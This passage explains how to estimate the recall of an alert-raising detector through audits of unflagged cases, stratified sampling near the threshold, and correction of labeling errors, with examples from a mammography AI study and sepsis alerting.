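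A useful lower bound on recall takes much more work. Showing that recall is at least 80% requires showing that the trigger missed no more than 225 positives. Auditing about 13,200 unflagged cases would be enough if none were positive, but the chance of that is only 26%. Auditing about 34,000 would be enough if no more than three were positive, and the chance of that is about 55%. The larger audit would take almost four times as much work as reviewing the 9,000 alarms.

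Sampling more heavily just below the threshold improves the estimate, since missed cases are usually more common there. If 20,000 cases near the threshold contain 80 of the 100 missed positives, an audit of 2,000 of them would find about eight, each representing ten. The remaining 971,000 cases still need a random sample, because they include the positives that the detector scored far below the threshold. If a sample of 5,000 contains no positives, there could still be up to about 580 among the 971,000.

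Labeling mistakes also matter more in the audit than in the review of alarms. If auditors wrongly label one in 1,000 negative cases as positive, the audit overestimates the number of missed cases by about 990, and a recall of 90% appears to be 45%. Getting a second opinion on every positive the audit finds corrects most of this error, and it takes little work because there are so few positives. Mixing audit cases with real alarms keeps auditors from telling them apart, but it can make fatigue worse. Adding 34,000 audit cases to the 9,000 alarms would lower the share of positives in the queue from 10% to about 2%.

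Some missed cases come to light over time without an audit. The retrospective part of the study of Google's mammography system followed 115,973 scans for 39 months and counted cancers that appeared after screening. By that standard, the first radiologist had caught 43.7% of the cancers and the software 54.1%. Some of the missed cancers were probably not yet visible on the scan, so these figures understate how well each detected the visible ones. Waiting is less useful for sepsis, because an untreated patient may recover or die without anyone recording the cause. An audit for sepsis requires physicians to review the records of a random sample of patients who had neither an alert nor treatment.
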